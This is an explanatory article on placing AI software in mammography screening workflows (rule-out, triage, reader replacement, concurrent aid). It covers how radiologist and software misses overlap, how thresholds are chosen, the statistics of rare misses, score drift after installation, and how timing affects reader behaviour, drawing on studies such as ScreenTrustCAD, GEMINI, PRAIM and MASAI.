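### What separate accuracies and reader studies leave out

Suppose a hospital knows only that its radiologists and its software each find 80 of every 100 cancers. Rule-out at the same threshold could find between 60 and 80 of them. It would find 60 if the radiologists and the software never missed the same cancer, and 80 if they missed exactly the same ones. Larger studies that measured the two sensitivities more precisely would not narrow this range.

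A reader study doesn't show how many cancers rule-out would find, either. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers without the tool and 88 with it, and assume generously that they accept all of its correct marks and otherwise read as before. The tool must then have flagged 8 cancers that the radiologists had missed, but the gain doesn't show how many of the other 80 it flagged. Rule-out would find 72 cancers if the tool flagged 72 of those 80, but only 20 if it flagged 20, and the reader study would report the same gain in both cases.

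Adding a standalone test would let the hospital work out the overlap by subtraction only if radiologists accepted every correct mark, and the University of Chicago study of older detection software found that they often don't. Suppose the tool finds 80 cancers on its own and radiologists find 4 more by using it. If they accepted every correct mark, the tool found 4 cancers that they had missed, and rule-out would find 76. If they accepted only one in four of the marks on cancers they had missed, the tool found 16 such cancers, and rule-out would find 64.

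The hospital needs to know, for each woman, whether the unaided radiologist flagged her scan, whether the tool flagged it, and whether she had cancer. Fanshawe and colleagues note that in simple cases, researchers may only need to publish a table that cross-tabulates these results. If one study tested the radiologist and another tested the tool, nobody can build that table. Analysts should then try the full range of possible dependence between their results and see how much the answer changes.

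Assuming independence requires no extra data, but it can be badly wrong. Fanshawe and colleagues give an example from bowel cancer, using a test for blood in stool. Of 1,309 patients with symptoms, 10 had cancer, and the first test flagged 9 of them. If a repeat test's misses were independent of the first test's, testing twice and acting on either positive result would raise sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90 percent, and it added 48 false alarms. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate. Repeating the same test is also an extreme case, since whatever caused the first miss may well cause another.

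### How much humans and software overlap on mammograms

Radiologists and software also tend to miss the same breast cancers, though not always. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation between their assessments in three mammogram collections, from the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations were 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45 respectively among cancers, but only 0.09, 0.07 and 0.29 among healthy cases. These are rough measures, particularly in the Swedish data, where the radiologists recorded only whether to recall the woman.

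Mastrianni and colleagues proved, for a broad class of statistical models, that a higher correlation between the human and the tool improves rule-out when it occurs among cancers and worsens it when it occurs among healthy cases. Both effects reverse for rule-in, in which the tool recalls women with high scores without a human reading. As in the worked example, rule-out benefits when the human and the tool agree on the cancers but raise false alarms about different women, because only shared flags lead to a recall. All three collections showed this pattern. Someone who assumes independence will therefore tend to overestimate both how many cancers rule-out loses and how many extra cancers a second reader finds.

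Two other studies include enough data to work out the overlap. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared Lunit's software with the first of two radiologists on 249,402 Danish mammograms. The software and the radiologist had almost the same sensitivity but disagreed on 23 percent of the cancers. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) describes a study in which Suzanne van Winkel's team used Transpara on 42,236 examinations. Sensitivity was lower in that study for both humans and software, presumably because it also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed later.

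The table shows the percentage of cancers flagged. The "both" figures for the first two studies and the "either" figures for the first and third come from applying the formulas above to the published results.

| | Human | Tool | Either | Both | Both, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühl and colleagues | 63.5 | 62.6 | about 75 | about 52 | 40 |
| Van Winkel's team, reported by Hall | 46.9 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 35.3 | 23 |
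| Mastrianni and colleagues, American images, strictest threshold | 76.3 | 72.3 | 86.4 | 62.2 | 55 |

The second row assumes that "combined" reading in that study meant recalling a woman if either the radiologist or the software flagged her. The third row comes from only 119 images with cancer. The three rows still agree well. In each, the tool was about as sensitive as the radiologist. It would have added 10 to 13 percentage points of sensitivity under the "either" rule and removed 11 to 14 under the "both" rule.

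All these figures come from old scans, and women flagged only by the software got no extra tests. In a better study, the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

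The two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses, the software's flags to 246, and all flags together to 269. So the software and at least one radiologist both flagged 227 of these cancers. Adding the software to double reading found 19 more cancers. If the hospital had instead used it at the same threshold to decide which scans the radiologists would read, they would never have seen the scans for 23 of their 250 cancers, or 9 percent. That loss is easy to overlook because the software alone found almost as many cancers as the two radiologists.

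The trial could not count cancers that all three readers missed, because women with three negative readings had no further tests. This doesn't affect the figures of 19 and 23. A more relevant limitation is that the radiologists could see the software's marks during the discussion, which may have affected whom they recalled.

### One product in three positions

The closest thing to a direct test of position is a simulation that used one product on one set of mammograms. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used the same Danish mammograms and Lunit software as Kühl and colleagues. The software was intended for use as a concurrent aid. The simulation's baseline was the original double reading with arbitration. The true outcomes came from registries and included 2,033 cancers, of which 558 were interval cancers.

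Elhakim and colleagues used the software in place of the first reader, in place of the second reader, and for triage. In the triage scenario, the software cleared women with low scores and recalled those with high scores, with no human reading in either case. The original double reading decided the rest.

| | Threshold (score out of 100) | Change in sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Change in human readings | Change in arbitration rate |
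|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | none | | 6.03 | | |
| Software replaces first reader | 80.99 | not significant | 6.09 | −48.8% | +0.99 points |
| Software replaces second reader | 80.99 | −1.58 points | 5.91 | −48.7% | +1.22 points |
| Triage | cleared below 3.36, recalled above 95.29 | +1.33 points | 6.14 | −49.7% | −0.88 points |

At a threshold of 80.99, the software had the same specificity as the average first reader. For triage, the researchers chose the pair of thresholds that left half the scans for humans and kept the overall recall rate unchanged.

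The two reader-replacement scenarios give the cleanest comparison because they used the same product, threshold and mammograms. Screening found 0.18 fewer cancers per 1,000 mammograms when the software replaced the second reader than when it replaced the first, or about 45 fewer in the whole sample. The likely reason is that the second readers were better. Denmark has no formal rule for assigning the two roles, but radiologists with at least ten years' experience did 68 percent of the second readings and only 12 percent of the first. According to Kühl and colleagues, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5 percent and second readers 67.8 percent. The software's sensitivity was 62.6 percent, close to that of the first readers but about five points below that of the second. A programme that divides readings differently might see no such gap, so advice that the software can replace one reader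 is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

Matching the accuracy of the person being replaced doesn't fully determine how the workflow performs either. An earlier simulation in the same Danish region, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, tested Transpara in place of the first reader. At one threshold, the software and the first reader each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers, but the workflow with the software found 1,555 and standard double reading found 1,509. The software had flagged 139 interval cancers and the first reader 39, so the software's detections presumably overlapped less with the second reader's. It also raised more false alarms at that threshold. At a stricter threshold that matched the first reader's specificity, the software alone found 1,197 cancers, about 100 fewer than the first reader. The workflow still found 1,522, which was not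 significantly different from double reading.

Triage performed best in the 2024 simulation, and the two formulas help to explain why. Clearing low-scoring scans follows the "both" rule, so it could only lose cancers that double reading had found. The whole gain must therefore have come from the automatic recalls, which follow the "either" rule. The subgroup results fit this explanation, since triage found fewer of the cancers the radiologists had originally detected but more of the interval cancers they had missed. The design used each rule where it did the least damage, clearing scans without a human reading only where cancer was rare and recalling women automatically only where false alarms were relatively few.

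Fan and colleagues cite a Norwegian simulation without the automatic recalls, in which different software cleared the low-scoring scans among 122,969 mammograms and humans read the rest. When the software cleared half of the scans, detection fell from 6.1 to 5.8 cancers per 1,000.

The triage result is less secure than the comparison between first and second readers. It rests on the assumption that recalling women with high scores and later interval cancers would have led to a diagnosis, but none of these women had the follow-up tests. An arbitrator could overrule the software in the other two scenarios, but no human could overrule a high score in the triage scenario. The researchers also had to simulate the arbitrator's decision wherever the software created a new disagreement. They chose the thresholds using the same mammograms on which they measured the results, which tends to make the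 software look more accurate than it is. Elhakim and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They recommend replacing only the first reader for now, because Danish guidelines do not allow software to replace both.

### Why pooled results do not isolate the effect of position

The meta-analysis by Sossavi and colleagues covers far more data and also groups its results by position. A ratio of 1 in the table means no change from the comparison workflow, which was usually double reading. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

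| Position | Studies | Cancer detection | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Reader replacement | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Concurrent aid | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

The rows differ in much more than position, so they don't show that concurrent aids find the most cancers or that triage is best at avoiding recalls. The studies used nine commercial products in several countries, and three of the studies compared the software with a single reader instead of two.

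Judging by its cancer counts, the German study by Leibig's team contributed about two-thirds of the statistical weight in the triage estimate for detection. Its sample contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, with about 29 cases detected per 1,000 examinations, compared with 4 to 10 in most of the other studies. Sossavi and colleagues rated its patient selection at high risk of bias. The concurrent-aid estimate is weak for a different reason, which is that it rests on two before-and-after comparisons, one Spanish and one American, in which the women screened with the software were different from those screened without it.

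In the reader-replacement group, much depended on what happened when the human and the software disagreed. In a German simulation by Heywang-Köbrunner's team, the screening programme recalled every woman whom either the human or the software flagged. Recalls rose from 2,390 to 4,551, while cancers found stayed at 115. In ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists discussed the flagged scans, one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, and recalls fell slightly. Both workflows count as reader replacement, so the software's position alone isn't enough to predict the number of recalls.

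Even the definition of a detected cancer can reverse a result. For the Danish simulation of Transpara, Sossavi and colleagues entered 1,425 cancers with the software and 1,479 without it, which looks like a loss of almost 4 percent. These figures include only cancers that double reading originally detected, so double reading scored 100 percent by definition and the software could not do better. When interval cancers were also counted in the original study, the workflow with the software found 1,555 cancers and double reading found 1,509. Other retrospective studies that count only screen-detected cancers will have the same bias against software.

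Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems, and Sossavi and colleagues list two more such comparisons. In Malmö, Sweden, Dahlblom's team simulated the use of Transpara on 14,772 examinations in which double reading had found 127 cancers. Triage, in which the tool clears low-scoring scans, would have found 121 cancers, and replacing a reader with the tool would have found 120, so position made almost no difference to detection. Recall rates differed more, at 2.8 percent with triage, 3.8 percent with reader replacement and 3.6 percent with double reading.

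Seker's team tested Lunit's software on 18,421 examinations in Turkey. Double reading had found 3.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 6.3 percent of women. Triage with automatic recall found 5.4 per 1,000, recalled 4.5 percent and cut initial readings by 70 percent. Replacing one reader while keeping a second human for flagged scans found about as many cancers (5.5 per 1,000), but recalled 5.9 percent and cut readings by only 23 percent. The researchers tuned the threshold on the same data, so these results probably overstate the improvement over double reading.

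A change of position therefore need not lower performance, and triage often performed best. Sossavi and colleagues also cite a simulation of nearly 1.9 million British, German and Swedish examinations, in which triage with automatic recall raised cancer detection by 8.3 percent and cut workload by 84 percent. An Australian simulation, *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, also found improvements, both when the software filtered out high-confidence cases and when it served as a second reader. In the final results of the MASAI trial, published after Sossavi and colleagues had finished their search, sensitivity was 80.5 percent with the software and 73.8 percent with standard double reading, at the same specificity, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*.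 But MASAI used the software for allocation, not rule-out, so a radiologist could still find a cancer that the software had scored low.

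## Thresholds, rare misses and cancers that go unchecked

In MASAI, a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the software had scored low. Rule-out removes that radiologist, so its safety depends on how many cancers get the lowest scores. Most test results for imaging software describe high scores, where the software raises alarms. Low scores are harder to study because missed cancers are rare and researchers may never learn about them.

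### Each position needs its own threshold

A second reader works best with a fairly high threshold, because people must review every alarm on top of their ordinary work, and they have already read any scan on which it misses a cancer. A rule-out tool needs a low threshold, because clearing a scan that shows cancer can delay the diagnosis by years, while sending a healthy woman's scan to a radiologist only leads to the reading it would have had without the tool. Elhakim and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 80.99 for reader replacement but cleared scans only below 3.36.

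Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a German study whose software tagged well over half of the scans as "normal". The software also had a "safety net", an alarm that alerted radiologists when they had called a highly suspicious scan normal. The maker, Vara, built a separate model for each task, optimising one for high sensitivity and the other for high specificity. It then calibrated the thresholds on older German screening data so that about 60 percent of scans would get the normal tag and 1.5 percent would trigger the alarm. The remaining scans got neither, and radiologists still read every scan.

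The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among the 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist read their scans with the software. This is good evidence for the safety net, but it doesn't show how many cancers were among the 154,891 scans tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues know of 20 such cancers only because radiologists read those scans and found them.

Suppose two tools each score 80 of 100 cancers above the alarm threshold, so they would look identical as second readers. The first gives the remaining 20 cancers middling scores, so a low rule-out threshold clears none of them. The second scores 10 of the 20 near zero, so the same threshold clears those 10.

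Real scores can be spread out in this way. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. A quarter of these mammograms scored at least 50 out of 100, which is promising for an AI used as a second reader, because screening had found none of these cancers. But a third scored below 10, and 15 percent scored below 5. Clearing the low-scoring mammograms would have made little difference to these women, since human readers had missed the cancers too, but the scores show that a cancer can fall far below the alarm threshold.

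### Four thresholds in GEMINI

The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland shows how much the choice of threshold matters when the women and the software stay the same. De Vries and colleagues used Mia, from Kheiron Medical Technologies, at four of its preset operating points, from OP1 (the most specific) to OP4 (the most sensitive). All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers.

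The live extra read used OP2. It raised 1,345 alarms, which led to 55 recalls and the detection of 11 more cancers. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and four had already been through arbitration once. The extra work was modest, with 63 percent of the reviews taking 30 seconds or less. Readers most often dismissed an alarm because the woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change. At OP1, the software would have raised 896 alarms and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers.

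De Vries and colleagues specified 17 workflows before collecting any data. Two used only the extra read, five used the software in place of the second human on some scans, and ten combined the two. The table compares some of them with ordinary double reading. Only the extra read at OP2 was live, and the workload figures assume that one person reviews each extra alarm.

| Workflow | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
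|---|---|---|---|
| Extra read at OP2 (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra read at OP1 | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Software replaces second human when it agrees with the first, OP1 | one fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Software replaces second human when neither it nor the first recommends recall, OP3 | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| The OP3 replacement plus the extra read at OP2 (primary workflow) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
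| Three other combinations | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

The primary workflow used the more sensitive OP3 to decide which scans needed no second human reader and the stricter OP2 to raise alarms. Its workload saving would fall to 25 percent if two people reviewed each alarm and to 19 percent if three did. The other six combinations also found more cancers with less reading, but increased recalls by 2.7 to 12 percent.

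These results are encouraging for programmes that want to keep a human reader. None of the 17 workflows tested rule-out, because at least one person read every scan. The software rejected 1,260 scans, 10.4 percent of those it received, as outside its intended use. If those scans still had ordinary double reading, the 31 percent saving would shrink to about 28 percent. An unrelated computer fault kept the scans of another 4,992 women from reaching the software, but cancer detection and recall rates for these women were similar to everyone else's.

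### How many cases it takes to show that misses are rare

The OP3 replacement workflow in GEMINI missed none of the 106 cancers that double reading had found. Surgeons have a similar result to interpret when an operation has had no complications so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for such cases. If no event occurs in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/n.

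The rule follows from the chance of seeing no misses. If a tool misses a share p of cancers, the chance that it flags all n cancers in a test set is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A tool that flags all 100 cancers in a test set could therefore still miss 3 percent of cancers. For the GEMINI workflow, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/106, or 2.8 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the tool would have to flag 300 cancers without a miss. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would have to screen about 60,000 women to find that many.

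A perfect result on a small test set can sound much stronger than it is. *Applying Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Detection in Radiology* describes a breast MRI model that flagged every malignant case and dismissed 39.7 percent of the scans without lesions. The data included only 77 malignant cases, according to AuntMinnie, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the miss rate is 3.9 percent. That limit holds only if the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. If they lowered it until the model missed nothing, a perfect score on those cases was guaranteed and the real uncertainty is larger.

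A programme may care more about the rate of cancer among the scans it clears. Suppose it will accept rule-out only if that rate is below 0.5 per 1,000 cleared scans. Setting 3/n equal to 0.0005 gives n = 6,000, so the programme would need about 6,000 cleared scans with no cancers.

Even a good tool could easily fail that test. In PRAIM as a whole, including women whose radiologists did not use the software, people found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans with a normal tag, or 0.17 per 1,000, well below the limit of 0.5. But a tool with that rate would have about a 64 percent chance of clearing at least one cancer in 6,000 scans. If it cleared one, the programme would need about 9,500 cleared scans to show that the rate was below 0.5 per 1,000. A realistic study should therefore include many more than 6,000 cleared scans, and its designers should expect a few misses.

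### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared scans that are free of cancer. It is always high when the disease is rare, so it is a weaker measure for rule-out than it seems. If 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, a program that calls every scan normal has a negative predictive value of 99.5 percent.

Bernstein and colleagues published enough data to show that the figure changes little. The table shows results for their 114,229 mammograms at different rule-out thresholds for Mirai, the open-source risk model.

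| Highest score cleared | Scans cleared | Cancers cleared | Cleared cancers that radiologists had recalled | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | 99.97% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 99.88% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 99.81% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 99.74% |
| Every scan | 100% | 864 | 716 | 99.24% |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the negative predictive value by only 0.14 percentage points, but the number of cancers in cleared scans rises from 49 to 223. Only the threshold of 0.02 gives fewer than 0.5 cancers per 1,000 cleared scans, and it clears 10 percent of all scans. At that threshold, 3 of the 11,287 cleared scans had cancer, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.7 per 1,000, which is above 0.5.

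The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard method that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This weights the two equally, which is hard to justify for rule-out. Bernstein and colleagues include the threshold as an illustration and don't recommend it for clinical use.

They also distinguish gross misses, all the cancers that the tool clears, from net misses, the ones that radiologists would have caught. At a threshold of 0.20 there are 223 gross misses and 141 net misses. Radiologists might make up for some of these by reading the remaining scans better. If they found 30 percent of the cancers they had previously missed among those scans, net misses would fall to 121 at 0.20 and disappear at 0.05. But the 30 percent is hypothetical, so the claim that a programme could clear 36 percent of scans without losing any cancers overall depends on an effect that nobody has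 measured here.

A limit on cancers per cleared scan can seem strict and still let the tool clear a substantial share of all cancers. *Artificial intelligence for triaging of breast cancer screening* (2023) pooled 156,852 examinations and found a threshold that cut radiologists' workload by 68.3 percent with a sensitivity of 93.1 percent. In a population with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, this would mean only about 0.5 cancers per 1,000 cleared scans (a negative predictive value of 99.95 percent), but the tool would clear about 7 percent of all cancers. A programme also needs to know that percentage and how many of those cancers its radiologists would have found.

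### Cancers missing from the test set

A report of zero missed cancers is only as reliable as the search for them. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and then to apply the 3/n rule. For screening software, the equivalent question is how the researchers determined who had cancer.

Many test sets include far more cancer than ordinary screening does, because a random sample of a few hundred women would contain only one or two cases. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used 220 patients, of whom 85 had cancer. Sensitivity measured on an enriched set can apply to ordinary screening if its cancers are typical, but the predictive values do not. Screening had found all 95 cancers in the 85 women. The software missed 8 of them, a sensitivity of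 92 percent for cancers that human screening can find. The set gives no information about cancers that both people and software would miss.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography software on scans from 115,973 women at five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software's sensitivity was 91.3 percent when they counted only screen-detected cancers, but 54.1 percent when they also counted cancers found during 39 months of follow-up. The follow-up added 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers found at the next routine screen, raising the total from 876 to 2,001.

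The software still did better than the first human reader, whose sensitivity was 43.7 percent with the same follow-up. Neither of the software's two figures measures its errors exactly, because the higher one leaves out every cancer that screening missed and the lower one includes tumours that were probably invisible or absent at the time of the mammogram.

To build this longer record, Kelly and colleagues sampled 25,000 women per service, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and normally required either a later screen or a cancer diagnosis. Local databases were missing some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases until each service matched its officially reported rate. They acknowledge that leaving out women who did not return may have excluded some who struggle to attend screening.

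Shorter follow-up can leave out a large share of the cancers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covered 306,839 British mammograms from 2017 to 2021 but recorded only 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 2.9 in the study by Kelly and colleagues. The populations differ, but the gap suggests that many interval cancers were missing, and the researchers expected data for the later years to be incomplete. The software flagged 41.2 percent of the recorded interval cancers.

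### When a flag on an interval cancer counts as a detection

Google's software flagged 25.0 percent of the interval cancers on the earlier mammograms. It marked the correct breast in 88 percent of these cases and the precise lesion in 58 percent. If it marks the wrong place, a radiologist may well dismiss the flag or test healthy tissue, so 25 percent is an upper estimate of the share of interval cancers the software could have helped find earlier.

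Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, examined this more closely in Norway, using a form of mammography that takes images in thin slices. Transpara gave 27 of 46 interval cancers (59 percent) an intermediate or high score, marking the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Three radiologists then reviewed the scans knowing where each cancer had appeared. They judged that only 10 of the 16 correctly marked cancers, or 22 percent of all 46, had been visible enough for a realistic chance of earlier diagnosis. The sample is small, but the drop from 59 to 22 percent suggests that simply counting flags overstates how many extra cancers the tool would help detect.

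Some flags may also be coincidental. In the Swiss study, three radiologists re-read the interval-cancer mammograms, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were. They saw nothing that warranted further tests in 82 of the 119 cases. Subelack and colleagues report that the software gave 11 of those 82 (13.4 percent) a score of at least 50, the same percentage as in a reference group without breast cancer. These figures are therefore not evidence that the software detected signs people cannot see, although some of the 11 high scores may reflect such signs.

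### Alarms that nobody followed up

Old screening data create the opposite problem, because women flagged only by the software had no further tests. A study that counts only screen-detected cancers, as the Danish simulation of Transpara did, can't credit the software with finding any extra ones. The same bias affects the British study of 306,839 mammograms, in which two AI workflows detected about 0.1 fewer cancers per 1,000.

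Following the women for longer helps, but it is slow. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* studied scans with high scores and no cancer diagnosis at a Norwegian hospital. The researchers required two more negative screening rounds to confirm that a woman had no cancer, which meant up to six years of follow-up. But a cancer that appears years later may not have been present when the AI flagged the scan.

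Kelly and colleagues simulated using Google's software as the second reader. The human–software pair flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had not, but did not flag 40 that the two humans had. The potential gain is large, but it depends on arbitrators agreeing with the software, which a companion study tested.

A live study can settle some of these cases. In GEMINI, people reviewed all 1,345 of the software's extra alarms, but only 55 women had further tests. The other 1,290 cases will remain uncertain until the three-year follow-up is complete. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alarms and rejected 1,156 of them. Eisemann and colleagues say these rejections could be correct decisions or missed opportunities, and they plan to find out through follow-up. Of the 204 cancers that radiologists diagnosed after an alarm, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, and some of those might never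 have become dangerous.

Unchecked alarms are mainly a problem when judging software as a second reader, because its value in that role comes from the extra cancers it finds. They matter much less for rule-out, which depends on the women with low scores. Those women also need follow-up, even though nothing on their scans seemed to call for it.

### When scores drift after installation

A well-chosen threshold can stop being suitable when machines or patients change. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software on 9,266 cases at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without affecting the women's care. They had set the thresholds using scans from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the software recommended recall for 11.3 percent of women at one service, where the first human readers recalled 3.8 percent, and 12.3 percent at the other, where they recalled 5.3 percent.

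After the researchers raised the thresholds, the software's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at the first service but only to 10 percent at the second. The first human reader at the second service recalled 4.7 percent, and the researchers had aimed for a gap of no more than two percentage points. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the shift. In the older data, the software had recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3 percent of those scanned on its predecessor.

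The software could still tell cancers from healthy scans. Its area under the curve for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data when the researchers defined cancer in a comparable way. This measure depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it stays the same if all the scores rise together, even though the number of women above a fixed threshold can double. A hospital that checked only the area under the curve would have missed the problem.

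GEMINI had a milder version of the same shift. At OP2, the software flagged 14.6 percent of scans, compared with 13.0 percent in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or a software update to the mammography machines as possible causes. Kheiron had recommended recalibration before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented it.

The consequences of drift depend on the tool's position. If scores rise, a second reader produces too many alarms, and staff notice quickly. A rule-out tool sends more scans to radiologists and saves less work, but it doesn't become more dangerous. If scores fall, the rule-out tool clears more scans and probably more cancers. The workload would fall straight away, but the missed cancers would only come to light later. The programme could monitor the share of scans that the tool clears, but that share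 also depends on which women attend. Kelly and colleagues saw large differences from week to week, which made real drift hard to recognise.

### After people stop reading the cleared scans

Researchers can estimate net misses before rule-out starts because radiologists are still reading the scans that the tool would clear. Eisemann and colleagues used such readings to simulate a version of PRAIM in which nobody read the scans with a normal tag. In the simulation, cancer detection was 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 percent in the real study, and recalls were 15 percent lower. Within the group that used the software, the simulated version would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists had found among those scans.

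If a programme made this change, it could no longer count those 20 cancers directly. Some would appear as interval cancers and others at the next screen. The programme could eventually count them among its gross misses, but it wouldn't know which ones a radiologist would have caught at the time. Experts could review the old scans, but knowing that some came from women with cancer may make them more suspicious than an ordinary reader.

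Human readings may become a less reliable check on the software even while radiologists still read every scan. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged scans when at least one of the two used the software's viewer, and 0.23 when neither did. The difference may be due to chance or to which scans they chose to read with the software. But radiologists who used the viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with a normal tag, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified scans. If they read the tagged scans less carefully, they would find fewer of the software's misses, and the tag would look safer than it is.

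A programme could still compare the AI with human readers by having people read a random sample of the scans it cleared, but the sample would need to be large. If the AI missed 0.23 cancers per 1,000 cleared scans, people reading 6,000 of them would expect to find one or two cancers, too few to tell whether the miss rate had doubled. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes*, a systematic review, concludes that definitive evidence on safety, especially on interval cancers, is still essential. MASAI has now reported its interval cancers, but a radiologist read every scan in that trial.

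### Findings the tool was never built to detect

A radiologist who reads a chest CT for lung nodules may also notice a widened aorta or a broken vertebra. Software that detects only nodules cannot report either. This does no harm when the software is a second reader, because the radiologist has already looked at the whole scan. If the software clears the scan and no radiologist reads it, the patient may get a normal result even though the software checked only for nodules.

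An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this loss. If the researchers record only whether each patient has a nodule, a scan with an aneurysm and no nodule counts as correctly cleared. A tool could get a perfect score and still miss every aneurysm in the test set. The Danish study of chest X-rays used a better criterion for rule-out, which was whether the X-ray was entirely unremarkable. The problem is probably smaller for mammograms, which show less of the body, but the screening studies above can't measure it because they count only breast cancer.

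Rare forms of the target disease can cause similar trouble. *Using deep learning to safely exclude lesions with only ultrafast breast MRI* describes a model with a sensitivity of 95 percent at one threshold and 98 percent at a lower one. At the higher threshold, the model missed a mucinous carcinoma, a rare type of breast cancer that appeared only once in its training data. The researchers suspect that the model had too few examples, though a single miss can't confirm this.

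A larger test set may still include very few cancers of a rare type. If it has three and the software flags all of them, the sample is too small for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula, (1 − p)³ = 0.05, gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the miss rate. The software could therefore be missing more than half of all cancers of that type.

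## How readers and arbitrators behave when the AI moves

Most of the simulations described so far assume that people would decide the same way in the new workflow as in the old one. But moving the AI can change when readers see its output, how much they trust it, how much cancer they expect to find, and which disagreements they have to settle.

### Seeing the output during or after the reading

Second readers and concurrent aids differ in when the radiologist sees the marks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this timing matters. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it.

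When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who answered before seeing the output. The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95 percent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

Closer agreement with the AI both helped and hurt accuracy. On the findings that experts dispute least, radiologists who saw the output from the start were more accurate when the AI was right (96 against 94 percent) and less accurate when it was wrong (62 against 66 percent). Across all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91 and 90 percent, and the AI alone scored 94 percent. With 19 participants, differences this small are uncertain.

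An older study of radiologists found a modest advantage for showing the marks later. Radiologists use CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) reports results for 16 experienced radiologists who read the same scans in three ways.

| | Unaided | Marks shown during the reading | Marks shown afterwards |
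|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps identified | 57.5% | 62.1% | 64.4% |
| Specificity | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Polyps of 6 mm or more found | 51.0% | 54.0% | 60.1% |

Only the marks shown afterwards improved detection of patients with polyps, and of polyps of 6 mm or more, by a statistically significant amount over unaided reading. Marks shown during the reading significantly helped the radiologists find smaller polyps. The difference between the two assisted methods could be due to chance, at least when results are counted by patient. Ten radiologists with no experience of these scans gained much more from marks shown during the reading than the first group did (39.1 to 53.2 percent), but nobody tested them with marks shown afterwards.

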